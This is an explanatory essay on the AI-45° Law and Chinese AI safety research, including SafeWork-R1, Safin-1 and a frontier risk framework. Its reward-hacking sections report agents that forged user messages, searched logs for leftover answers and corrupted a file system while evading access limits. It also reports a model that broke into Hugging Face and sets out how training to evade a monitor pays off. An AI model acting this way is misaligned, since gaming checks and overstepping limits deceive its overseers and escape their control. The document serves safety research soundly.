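Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, presented the idea at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. According to the *Xinmin Evening News* (2024), a Shanghai newspaper, he showed a chart on which capability grew exponentially while safety techniques remained scattered and came after the fact. He called this pattern "lame" (跛脚) and attributed it to unequal investment, saying that safety had less systematic research, fewer talented people, weaker commercial incentives and less computing power. His Chinese name for the principle, 平衡律, means "law of balance". He said development could fluctuate around the 45° line in the short term but should not stay below it for long. Nor should it stay above the line for long, because that would hold back progress and industrial use.

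That December, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) set out the idea in a position paper that reports no experiments. Zhou, who also holds a chair at Tsinghua University, is one of its four authors. The paper argues that capability and safety should ideally improve "at the same rate". It uses the term "crippled AI" for systems below the 45° line, where capability is ahead of safety. The term can mislead, since these systems are powerful but fragile.

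They blame this condition on safety measures that developers add after building a model. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, uncovers particular faults but cannot cover every threat. People can remove or alter the watermarks that identify AI-generated content. Guardrails, the filters around a finished model, often make it less flexible and less useful. The graph's red lines, which represent irreversible catastrophes, are at the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low. A yellow line serves as an early warning.

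Yang and colleagues say much less about the space above the line. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later position paper that shares two authors with the first, says that rising above the line "may unnecessarily stall innovation". Yang and colleagues allow development "some flexibility" to stray from the line within "a defined range" but never define the range. The monograph *Physical AI* (2026), which adopts the principle for AI that works in laboratories and power plants, also permits short-term fluctuation without giving a figure. A developer whose safety work had lagged for a year could not tell from these texts whether it had strayed too far.

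### The Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI

Yang and colleagues propose a technical approach to staying near the 45° line, called the Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The ladder draws on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three kinds of question about causes: which things occur together, what will happen if we change something, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. Yang and colleagues assign a layer of safety techniques to each kind.

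At the approximate alignment layer, which corresponds to "what goes with what", a model learns from examples which answers people find acceptable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on questions paired with good answers. In machine unlearning, they try to remove the influence of particular data, such as personal information. A model trained this way may refuse to explain how to build a bomb because the request resembles others it learned to refuse, but answer when someone words it differently.

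The intervenable layer corresponds to "what will happen if we change something". It is meant to let people trace a model's reasoning step by step and correct it while the model runs. Its techniques include training on feedback, using AI to help people supervise stronger AI, and mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers alter a model's internal features and see how its behaviour changes.

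At the reflectable layer, the model itself would check its decisions against human values, use an internal model of the world to predict their consequences, and evaluate what would have happened if it had chosen differently. The paper also proposes that groups of models check one another's reasoning.

A separate scale of five levels describes what an AI system does that people need to trust. The systems in the table are illustrations.

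| Level | What people need to trust | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | That the system recognises what is in front of it | A program that finds tumours in X-rays |
| Reasoning | That its conclusions follow from what it knows | OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering |
| Decision-making | That it chooses an acceptable action | A self-driving car deciding whether to brake |
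| Autonomy | That it behaves well over a long task without supervision | An OpenClaw agent managing someone's email |
| Collaboration | That it works safely with people and other AI systems | A team of software agents sharing a project |

Each level builds on the one before, and the need for reflection grows with each level. Yang and colleagues think that trustworthy perception requires no techniques from the reflectable layer, while trustworthy reasoning requires a few. An X-ray program can be very reliable without evaluating what it might have done differently, but an agent with access to someone's email should assess the consequences before deleting anything.

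Researchers have placed the same method in different layers. In his 2024 speech, Zhou put current methods of aligning models with human preferences in the bottom layer. Five months later, he and his co-authors put the best known of these, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in the middle layer. Sun and colleagues moved it back to the bottom in 2025. The middle layer is supposed to make a model's reasoning traceable, but this method trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, without showing an operator the reasoning behind them. Counting every chatbot trained this way as "intervenable" therefore overstates the industry's progress through the layers.

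Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay, also questions how the ladder sorts its entries. Machine unlearning sits a layer below training on feedback, although both often work by fine-tuning a model away from bad behaviour. Some entries, such as mechanistic interpretability, are more research goals than tools developers can already rely on. The essay concludes that the ladder points to useful areas of research but is not a detailed plan. It also credits Zhou with acting on his words, since his laboratory supports one of the largest and best groups of AI safety researchers in China.

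### The argument for the line

The case for the AI-45° Law can be set out in five premises and a conclusion.

1. The capability of AI is growing much faster than its safety.
2. The further capability runs ahead of safety, the greater the risk of catastrophe.
3. Safety measures added after a model is built cannot close the gap.
4. Keeping safety far ahead of capability for long also has a serious cost.
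5. Capability and safety are measurable on scales that make "the same rate" meaningful.
6. Therefore developers should raise the two at the same rate over the long run.

Premise 1, that safety is falling further behind capability, is better supported for effort than for results. Zhou's complaint about investment is plausible, and he was still making a similar one two years later. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that he wrote in the CAC's magazine that companies build models first and add guardrails later. Sun and colleagues plot scores from a public benchmarking site and find that leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, score higher on capability than on safety. This does not show that safety lags, because the safety benchmarks may simply be harder. Scores from a single date also cannot show whether capability is improving faster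 than safety.

Premise 2, which links the gap to catastrophe, depends on which capabilities grow. Getting much better at translating poetry and learning to plan a cyberattack may move a model the same distance to the right on the graph, but only the second makes it far more dangerous. The premise is true of dangerous capabilities, but the horizontal axis measures capability in general. Equal progress in safety and capability might also be too little. If a more capable model can do more damage each time it fails, its failures must become rarer just to keep the expected harm constant.

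The laboratory's later work complicates premise 3. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Zhou, improve the safety of four finished models in rounds. An automated system attacks the current model, collects the attacks that succeed and searches for a way to train against them. The researchers kept X-Teaming, a method that adapts its attack over several turns of conversation, out of training. The average share of X-Teaming attacks that succeeded fell from 86.01 to 31.45 per cent, compared with 56.69 per cent for the best of the leading commercial models they tested. Safety training added later can evidently do a great deal, but almost a third of these attacks still worked. Zheng and colleagues would also say that safety training is no longer an afterthought when it is repeated at every update.

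Premise 4, that too much safety has drawbacks, is convincing only for some kinds of safety. A chatbot that refuses every medical question is useless to patients, and a regulator that demanded such refusals would hold back a good product. Strong protection against model theft has no such effect on users. It costs money, but it is prudent to have it ready before the model becomes dangerous. Zhou himself asked for technology that puts safety first while allowing capability to keep growing, which is hard to reconcile with a line that gives safety and capability equal weight. TC260's statement of principles contains the same tension.

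Even if all five premises were true, the AI-45° Law would be a voluntary norm rather than a scientific law. Yang and colleagues call it a "guiding principle". It would be false as a description, because they say that current development departs sharply from the line, and they do not forecast that the industry will return to it. It is also unclear whether the norm applies to the whole field of AI, which the 2024 paper mostly discusses, or to individual models, which Sun and colleagues plot. If it applies to the field, a careful developer may need to do extra safety work to make up for careless ones, rather than looking after only its own models.

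### Measuring two things on one graph

Premise 5 is the weakest because capability and safety have no common unit. An angle of 45 degrees is meaningful only once someone has chosen units for both axes. Doubling the number of points awarded for safety makes the same history of AI look steeper, even though no model has changed.

Suppose a developer updates a model that was exactly on the 45° line. The model now solves 70 of 100 test tasks, up from 50, and resists 99 per cent of attempts to make it misbehave, up from 90 per cent. The question is which side of the line it is now on.

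| Way of counting | Change in capability | Change in safety | Which improved more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Up 20 | Up 9 | Capability |
| Failures | From 50 to 30 per 100 tasks, or 1.7 times fewer | From 10 to 1 per 100 attacks, or 10 times fewer | Safety |

Measured in percentage points, the update has a slope of 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45, an angle of about 24 degrees, so the new model falls below the line. If the axes instead measure failures, with one unit representing a tenfold reduction, safety rises by log₁₀(10 ÷ 1) = 1 and capability by log₁₀(50 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.22. The slope is then about 4.5 and the angle about 77 degrees, so the same model is well above the line. The developer should therefore do more safety work under the first measure, but has done more than the line requires under the second.

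Both counts are correct, and which one is more useful depends on the attacker. If each attempt is independent, the new model greatly reduces the chance that someone who tries ten times will succeed at least once, from 65 per cent to about 10 per cent. Someone who tries a hundred times is almost certain to get through the old model and still has a 63 per cent chance with the new one. Blocking 99 per cent of attempts is therefore a poor result if one success is enough to obtain instructions for a biological weapon.

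Percentage scores also stop at 100, so the new model, at 99 for safety, can gain at most one more point. If its capability rises by another 20 points, its safety score cannot match that gain, however good the safety work. A model's position relative to the line can also differ from its direction. If we don't assume that the old model started on the line, its raw scores of 90 for safety and 50 for capability put it far above. The new model, at 99 and 70, is still above the line but has moved closer to it. The two versions of the law disagree about this case, because Yang and colleagues define the law by rates of improvement, whereas Sun and colleagues warn about time spent below the line.

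The choice of tests creates another problem. A safety score depends on which attacks the testers know, so a newly published attack can lower the score of a model that has not changed. A single score must also combine very different failures. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), an article from a service of China's state news agency, describes students at the laboratory asking models about the geography of a nonexistent "Azkaban Desert" in central Africa. Inventing an answer counts as a safety failure, as does helping a terrorist. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) traces the habit of reducing performance to one score to a testing tradition that developed around maximising capability. An average works fairly well for capability, but a good average safety score can hide one disastrous weakness.

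The two axes may not be independent. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. A developer using such a benchmark could move up the 45-degree line by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

### How the laboratory's researchers respond

Yang and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that existing evaluations lack the theoretical grounding for a comprehensive assessment. They call for scientific consensus on the risks and on where to set the warning thresholds. The permitted flexibility also weakens the objection, since a rough guide does not need exact units. But it does not resolve the problem in the worked example, where changing the way of counting moves the angle from 24 degrees to 77.

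Sun and colleagues go further and introduce a "safety margin", a set of conditions that a system either meets or fails. They assume that developers will at some point have a system that meets the conditions, and that any such system can be upgraded so that the next version does too. By mathematical induction, every later version upgraded this way is safe.

The proof is valid, but its second assumption already contains nearly everything one would want to prove. Sun and colleagues themselves expect that assumption to fail at times, since they add a "reset-and-recover" procedure for risks that exceed the existing safeguards. Under this procedure, developers halt development, redefine the margin, and rebuild from a version they can verify. The margin solves the problem of units, since a yes-or-no test doesn't need a common scale for safety and capability. But it also makes the 45-degree line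 unnecessary, because whether a model gained 5 points of capability or 50, the only question would be whether it still met the conditions.

In practice the researchers have looked for improvements in safety that do not sacrifice capability. Zheng and colleagues accept an update only if it makes the model safer without making it much worse at following instructions or much more prone to refuse harmless requests. They measure these losses against the original model, so that small losses cannot pile up unnoticed over many rounds. The procedure does not require equal gains in safety and capability, and the gains were unequal in SafeWork-R1, a model that the laboratory trained with the law as its stated guiding principle. *SafeWork-R1* (Wang, 2025) reports improvements of 46.54 per cent on safety benchmarks and 13.45 per cent on general ones.

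These results do not contradict the law, because a developer that starts below the line ought to improve safety faster than capability. They do suggest that the law's practical meaning is more modest than the graph, namely that researchers should look for methods that improve both safety and capability, or at least improve one without damaging the other. Researchers can test whether a method does this without measuring safety and capability in a common unit. Xinhua Silk Road lists other work as proof that the law is moving from concept to practice, including safety evaluations of nearly a hundred models and training for more than 200 companies in Shanghai. This work may well be useful, but the article includes no measurements showing whether any model was on the line before or after it.

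### Continuous balance and if-then commitments

Logogram notes that Zhou's graph resembles an earlier one from METR, the non-profit behind responsible scaling, and suggests it may have influenced him. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) puts dangerous capabilities on the horizontal axis and protective measures on the vertical one. But the graphs differ in two ways. METR's horizontal axis excludes harmless abilities such as translating poetry. METR also wants protection to stay ahead of danger, so it does not fault a developer for having more protection than it needs.

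An if-then commitment also requires action at set points, whereas the AI-45° Law requires balance at all times. Christopher Painter, in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, describes such commitments as a kind of roadmap. On a graph, the requirement would look like a staircase, staying level while a model gains harmless skills and jumping when it gains a dangerous one.

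The two approaches can therefore lead to opposite advice for a developer. For example, a model's general score might rise by 20 points because it has become better at translation and school mathematics, while it gains no dangerous ability and resists the same share of attacks as before. Under the AI-45° Law, safety has fallen behind, and the developer should invest in safety, or slow down if the gap persists. Under an if-then commitment, the model has crossed no threshold, so the developer can carry on.

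A second hypothetical model's capability and safety scores each rise by one point, but one of its few new skills is guiding a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The model satisfies the law because it has moved exactly along the 45-degree line. An if-then commitment is clearly better here because it would require the developer to put strong safeguards in place before release, and perhaps to hold the model back.

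Yang and colleagues could reply that their yellow line, which is meant to complement responsible scaling policies, should catch the second model even though the 45-degree line does not. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, and models past it need stricter safeguards. But the yellow line is itself a threshold, so in the more dangerous of the two cases, the if-then part of their proposal would trigger the safeguards. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later report from the laboratory, also uses the law as its guide but sorts risks into green, yellow and red zones.

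Strengthening safeguards continuously as capability grows has an advantage when a developer misses the threshold that should have triggered new ones. METR concedes that the science of testing for catastrophic risks is very new and that tests may miss the early signs. In 2026, OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, which shows how a developer can discover a dangerous ability after the safeguards were due. A company that had been strengthening its safeguards all along would have been better prepared for that mistake.

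The 2024 paper gives developers little help in deciding when to pause. METR asks each developer to state whether it is prepared to pause when protection falls behind. A developer below the 45-degree line can return to it by speeding up safety work or slowing capability development, but Yang and colleagues do not say how wide or long-lasting a gap would require it to slow down.

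## Training methods meant to raise safety and capability together

Shanghai AI Laboratory's main evidence that safety and capability can grow together is SafeWork-R1, a model it trained under the AI-45° Law and presented in July 2025. The model reasons at length before answering questions about text and images. Zhou Bowen was the project's scientific director. The team reports that its training made the model both safer and more capable than the one it started from. If other developers could do the same, they would have less reason to fear that safety work will put them behind their competitors.

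### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

The team started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and applied a procedure it calls SafeLadder. Most of the procedure is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. SafeLadder has four stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model studies worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, many of them produced by more capable "teacher" models.
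2. **Reinforcement learning on several tasks.** The model first practises general tasks alone, then practises general, safety and value tasks together.
3. **Training for shorter reasoning.** The team had noticed that reasoning models often write out sensitive material while thinking, even when their final answer is safe.
4. **Training in search.** The model learns to look things up and to state how confident it is in its answer.

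In the second stage, the team taught general skills first and then added safety training, while the model kept practising the general skills. The team chose this order because it had found that a model tends to lose its safety training when it later learns complex tasks, and because it thinks a more capable model can better recognise hidden risks. The researchers expected safety and capability to interfere with each other, and scheduled the training to limit this.

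Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers. A simple program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but cannot determine whether advice is dangerous, so the laboratory trained three further models, called verifiers, to make such judgements.

| Verifier | What it judges | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Whether an answer is safe, unsafe, illogical or an unnecessary refusal | About 45,000 samples combining text and images, plus public safety datasets and ordinary harmless questions |
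| Value | Whether an answer is "good" or "bad" by human values | About 80,000 samples from more than 70 kinds of situation |
| Knowledge | Whether an answer is correct and well supported | Questions from ten disciplines, with lucky guesses counted as bad answers |

In the second stage, the reward for each answer is a weighted sum:

Reward = w₁ × attention to the image + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × performance on the task

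The task term covers safety, values and factual accuracy. The team gave the four terms similar weights so that none would dominate. Without the helpfulness term, a model could earn a high safety score by refusing everything.

### Gains and losses

The results, in per cent, compare SafeWork-R1 with its base model and with three Western models that were current in mid-2025. Much stronger models have since replaced all three.

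| Test | Base model | SafeWork-R1 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four safety tests | 63.4 | 89.2 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| SIUO, one of the four | 38.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 | 62.8 | 76.7 |
| FLAMES (values, in Chinese) | 39.1 | 65.3 | 33.3 | 38.1 | 16.8 |
| M³oralBench (moral responses) | 75.7 | 70.9 | 61.7 | 72.5 | 86.8 |
| Average of five reasoning tests | 61.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 72.6 | 84.2 |
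| OlympiadBench, one of the five | 40.4 | 59.9 | 49.0 | 68.5 | 81.8 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.3 | 74.9 | – | – | – |

The laboratory reports its gains in safety and general ability as percentages of the base model's scores. In percentage points, the averages in the table rose by 25.8 for safety and 7.7 for reasoning. About half of the safety gain comes from SIUO, a test in which the text and the picture are each harmless alone but dangerous together, as when someone asks for ideas for a memorable pose and attaches a photograph of an unfenced cliff. About half of the reasoning gain comes from OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

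SafeWork-R1 also became worse at some things. Its score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell by 11.4 points, enough that a business that needs answers in a fixed format would notice. The SafeWork-R1 paper describes this as "no significant drop", which is hard to accept because the loss is larger than the average gain in reasoning.

The comparison with Western models depends heavily on the choice of tests. Two members of the SafeWork-R1 team, Yan Teng and Yixu Wang, also helped create FLAMES, the test on which the model has its largest lead. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT found that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. A Western model may therefore do badly on FLAMES partly because its developers were aiming for different values.

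### Problems with the safety tests

The team also tested the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In conversations of several turns, 90.24 per cent of its responses were harmless, compared with 60.62 per cent for the base model and 81.02 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the Western models in this test.

However, the safety verifier that scored answers during training also judged the jailbreak tests. If it overlooks some kind of harmful answer, training can reward that kind of answer and the tests will count it as harmless. This is a real possibility, because the verifier misjudged about one answer in seven on the laboratory's own test set. The researchers read some of the conversations themselves and found harmful content that the verifier had not rated as very harmful, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Some other results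 are less vulnerable to this problem. For example, GPT-4o judged whether the model refused harmless questions too often.

Another experiment casts some doubt on how much of SafeWork-R1's safety is "intrinsic" to the model, as the laboratory intends. When the team used separate models to choose among possible continuations as SafeWork-R1 wrote, its safety score on 1,000 test prompts rose from 77.1 to 93.8. This outside safeguard is useful, but the gain also means that the model's own training had left considerable room for improvement.

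A high safety score is also poor evidence about dangerous capability. These tests mostly measure whether a model recognises risks and refuses harmful requests, rather than what it could do for someone who bypassed the refusals. SafeWork-R1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, rose from 50.5 to 59.6. A model that knows more science and refuses more reliably is probably safer in ordinary use, but it may be more useful to an attacker who removes its safeguards.

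The laboratory also applied its method to three other models, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The rate of harmful answers on the StrongREJECT test fell from 62.0 to 0.2 per cent for a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. That model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 67.1 to 74.2, while two other capability scores fell by one or two points. These results are good, but a replication by another group with its own verifiers and tests would be more convincing.

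### The alignment tax

Western researchers have long argued about an "alignment tax", the capability a model loses when its developers make it safe. The tax matters because competing developers will be tempted to avoid it. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that alignment training made a model worse at some standard language tasks, though mixing in some of the model's original training reduced the loss. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) found that alignment training made small models less capable but improved large ones. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) argues that safety training makes reasoning models reason less well. The SafeWork-R1 team cites *Safety Tax* as an example of the view that safety training reduces capability, which the team's own results contradict.

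SafeWork-R1 shows that a model can improve in safety and in most kinds of reasoning during the same course of training. The safety training may still have reduced the model's capability, because the model also received a great deal of general training that the base model never had. If the general training alone would have raised the reasoning average from 61.2 to 73, for example, the safety training would have lowered it by about 4 points, even though the finished model, at 68.9, is better than the base model. To measure this effect, the laboratory would need to compare SafeWork-R1 with a model that had received all of the general training and none of the safety training.

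If safety training reduced a model's capability, the commercial case for the AI-45° Law would weaken, since a competitor could skip the training and sell a better model. This would not refute the law, which doesn't require safety to come without trade-offs. Safety measures may also use resources that a capability score doesn't measure, such as the extra computing that OpenAI's new monitoring requires.

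The Chinese and American methods are similar in practice. OpenAI mixed ordinary language training into its alignment training, and SafeLadder mixes general tasks into its safety training, both to preserve the model's existing abilities.

### Safin-1 and removable safety

The laboratory took a different approach in a later family of models. *Safin-1* (2026) builds on Sun and colleagues' argument that developers should integrate safety into a model's reasoning instead of layering it on top. As it reads, the model stores snapshots of its internal state and retrieves those relevant to the current text. The researchers then add a "Safety State", a stored memory trained on harmful and harmless examples, which the model can draw on in the same way. They leave the rest of the model unchanged.

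The Safety State reduced the average jailbreak success rate by 42.3 per cent in a 4-billion-parameter model and by 52.3 per cent in a 35-billion-parameter one. It also caused far fewer unnecessary refusals than a standard fine-tuning method. Before the Safety State was added, the new memory design had raised the average score on ten capability tests from 66.79 to 69.20 in the smaller model and from 76.25 to 78.35 in the larger one.

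Safety and capability both improved, but the capability gain came from the memory design and the safety gain from the Safety State, so the experiment does not show that safety and capability help each other. The Safety State is detachable, which makes it convenient for a developer to update, but anyone else with full access to the model could presumably remove it. The researchers call the work an initial exploration.

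The laboratory's risk evaluations also suggest that how well safety work succeeds, and how much it affects capabilities, vary with the risk. In February 2026 Chen and colleagues reported a method that reduced models' ability to shift opinions by up to 62.36 per cent without harming their general capabilities. But safety reminders and instructions in the prompt gave "only superficial protection" to agents that develop unsafe behaviour as they work.

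### Peking University on why alignment wears off

Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of many Chinese groups working on these problems. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. Two single months are only a rough guide to the trend, and the number of papers is a poor measure of their quality. Universities, state-backed institutes and companies all contribute, and not all of them share the laboratory's view that safety and capability can readily grow together.

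Peking University's alignment group gives a reason to expect the opposite. A language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, when it learns to predict a large body of text. Developers then align it with a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), the group measures how well a model has learned each dataset by how much the model can compress it, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store.

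The researchers find that further training changes how well a model compresses each dataset it learned from earlier, and the smaller the dataset, the larger the change. In the simplest case, if the pre-training data were 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, compression of the alignment data would change 10,000 times as much. The model forgets its good behaviour and keeps what it learned in pre-training. The researchers call this "elasticity" because the model springs back towards its earlier state.

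In the group's experiments, elasticity became stronger as model size and the amount of pre-training data increased. Increasing these is two of the main ways developers raise capability, so scaling up a model may also make its alignment easier to undo. Developers would then need to do more safety work to maintain the same protection.

The mathematical argument for elasticity relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, and the researchers did not test the effect systematically throughout pre-training and alignment because of the cost. Elasticity also concerns how long a model's safety lasts under further training, not how safe it is on release, so it is compatible with both SafeWork-R1's good scores and the Shanghai team's observation that models lose safety training when they later learn complex tasks.

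### Zeng Yi's super co-alignment

Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI is concerned with AI that becomes more capable than the people supervising it. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2025) proposes that people and AI should adapt to each other over time. Co-authors Yaodong Yang and Boyuan Chen are at Peking University, so the two agendas share researchers as well as a subject.

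The proposal combines external oversight, in which people keep the final decision, with alignment that comes from within the system. An AI with some understanding of itself and others would work out what people want and consider their well-being without needing an instruction for every case. On this view, some capabilities are a means to safety, because a system must understand people's intentions to respect them reliably. This understanding becomes more important as the system's work becomes harder for people to check.

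The weak point is the step from understanding people to caring about them. A fraudster can understand his victims well without caring about them. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, notes that the model that broke into Hugging Face acted against safety instructions it appeared to understand. Zeng and his colleagues would say that such a model lacks empathy. They may be right, but their proposal is conceptual, and it is not clear how a developer would train or test for empathy.

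### Reward hacking at DeepSeek and Xiaomi

Chinese companies usually meet the problem in a more practical form called reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. For instance, an agent asked to repair a program might find the published solution instead of working one out. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform where DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One unit of the platform runs about 3 million isolated environments on a typical day. The paper reports that agents searched log files for leftover answers, forged messages from users and looked online for existing solutions. After DeepSeek restricted their access to files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and corrupted the file system, which then shut down.

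DeepSeek has a commercial reason to prevent agents from cheating on tests. If an agent can pass a test by cheating, the company can no longer judge from its score whether it can do the work, and training on that score teaches the agent to cheat better. Preventing cheating therefore improves both safety and capability, and DeepSeek would have reason to do it even without the AI-45° Law.

DeepSeek's remedy is to limit which files, internal channels and websites each agent can reach. Huang and colleagues concede that these controls "address only part of the problem", and their experiments measure the platform's speed and memory use, not how much the cheating declined. The controls also don't change the agent's underlying tendencies. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents still looked for exploits during tests, despite the company's precautions.

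Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes early signs of reward hacking, which the researchers countered by adding examples of good behaviour partway through training. They also had an agent search the training environments for ways to cheat, closed the gaps it found and repeated the process until it could find no more. This procedure is sensible, but it protects only against tricks the agent can find.

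Some evidence suggests that the training that makes models more capable also makes them more likely to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two DeepSeek models with the same basic design and pre-training data. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from worked examples, cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 per cent. OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern, with rates of 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.8 per cent for the reasoning model o1. The paper describes this as a strong association, not proof of cause, because the models also differed in other parts of their training.

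Baum offers an explanation based on incentives. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and loses 1 point if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it breaks the rule and 50 per cent of the time if it obeys. If the monitor catches half of the violations, breaking the rule earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points on average, which is less than the 0.5 points for obeying. But if more training teaches the agent to avoid detection, so that the monitor catches only a fifth of violations, breaking the rule earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points, and the agent becomes more successful and less safe. SafeLadder could have the same problem, because its safety verifier is also an imperfect monitor.

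This outcome is avoidable, since a better monitor or a larger penalty can make obedience the better strategy again. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely than their predecessors to cheat on complex tasks, even though they are more capable. One kind of safety may still improve while another does not. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported from its own testing platform that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

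## Capability thresholds in the Shanghai framework and in Western policies

The AI-45° Law sets no fixed point at which a developer should stop. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed such points in their July 2025 Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It has yellow lines, which are early warnings, and red lines, which mark intolerable risk. The framework is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a responsible scaling policy, although the two organisations wrote it for others to adopt and cannot require them to do so.

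Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. In November, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the name Zhipu AI now uses abroad, published a companion for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It keeps the structure of version 2.0 but changes the parts that work only if the developer still controls the model after release.

### Six stages and three zones

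The framework has six stages. A developer identifies the ways its model could cause severe harm, sets thresholds, tests the model, compares the results with the thresholds, reduces the risk, and maintains the committees and lines of accountability that oversee the other five stages. AI45Lab's project website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, groups the risks by source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, loss of control from a model's tendency to undermine control, and accidents from human error or a model's misjudgement. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between the technology and the institutions around it.

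The developer uses the comparison with the thresholds to place a model in one of three zones. A green model is safe enough for routine release with continued monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, which under version 2.0 can mean checking users' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where customers use the model. If a model is red, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk. The developer assigns a zone separately for each kind of risk, so one model can be green for hacking and yellow for persuasion.

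### Environment, threat source and capability

A developer sets the lines by considering the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together. The deployment environment includes where people use the model and what oversight exists there. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards.

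For cyberattacks, Chen and colleagues consider environments ranging from criminal servers to a state's covert operations, and threat sources ranging from attackers who want to cut costs to government-backed groups. The capabilities include knowledge of computer security as well as general skill in reasoning, coding and using tools. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario in which environment, threat source and capabilities combine in a way that could contribute to that outcome.

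Like the Shanghai framework, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) derives thresholds from the pathways that lead to severe outcomes. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading American developers. But the Shanghai framework gives more weight to context than most company policies do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which classifies applications by level of risk, with company frameworks, which start from what a model can do. The Shanghai framework's three-part analysis combines these approaches, because a model that is acceptable in a supervised laboratory may be unacceptable on a public website.

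Tse and colleagues add a fourth element, societal resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their examples include cybersecurity defences and a requirement that companies that make DNA check the sequences customers order. A model crosses a threshold when the other three elements together exceed what society can absorb, so a model that is too dangerous today might become acceptable with better defences.

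The idea is reasonable, but it makes the threshold hard to check. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of the four elements instead of a test for each. Two careful developers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and an outsider could not easily show that either was wrong. It is also unclear whose resilience counts. A model that people can download anywhere will reach countries that don't screen DNA orders, so a cautious developer would have to plan for the least prepared country.

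### The July 2025 tests

Chen and colleagues first applied the framework to 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen were open-weight, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and five were proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The open-weight models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The researchers ran three of the 18 models with and without extended reasoning.

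| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking challenges; completing an attack without help | All models green |
| Biological and chemical | Hazardous knowledge, willingness to share it, and skill at finding errors in laboratory protocols | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
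| Strategic deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberately poor performance in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to pursue the assigned goal while secretly pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
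| Collusion | Several agents cooperating to defraud people | No zone assigned |

Chen and colleagues concluded that no model had crossed a red line. They assigned no zone for collusion because they regard it as a systemic risk, which they cannot judge from a model's capability alone. They warned that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion had gradually worsened in newer models.

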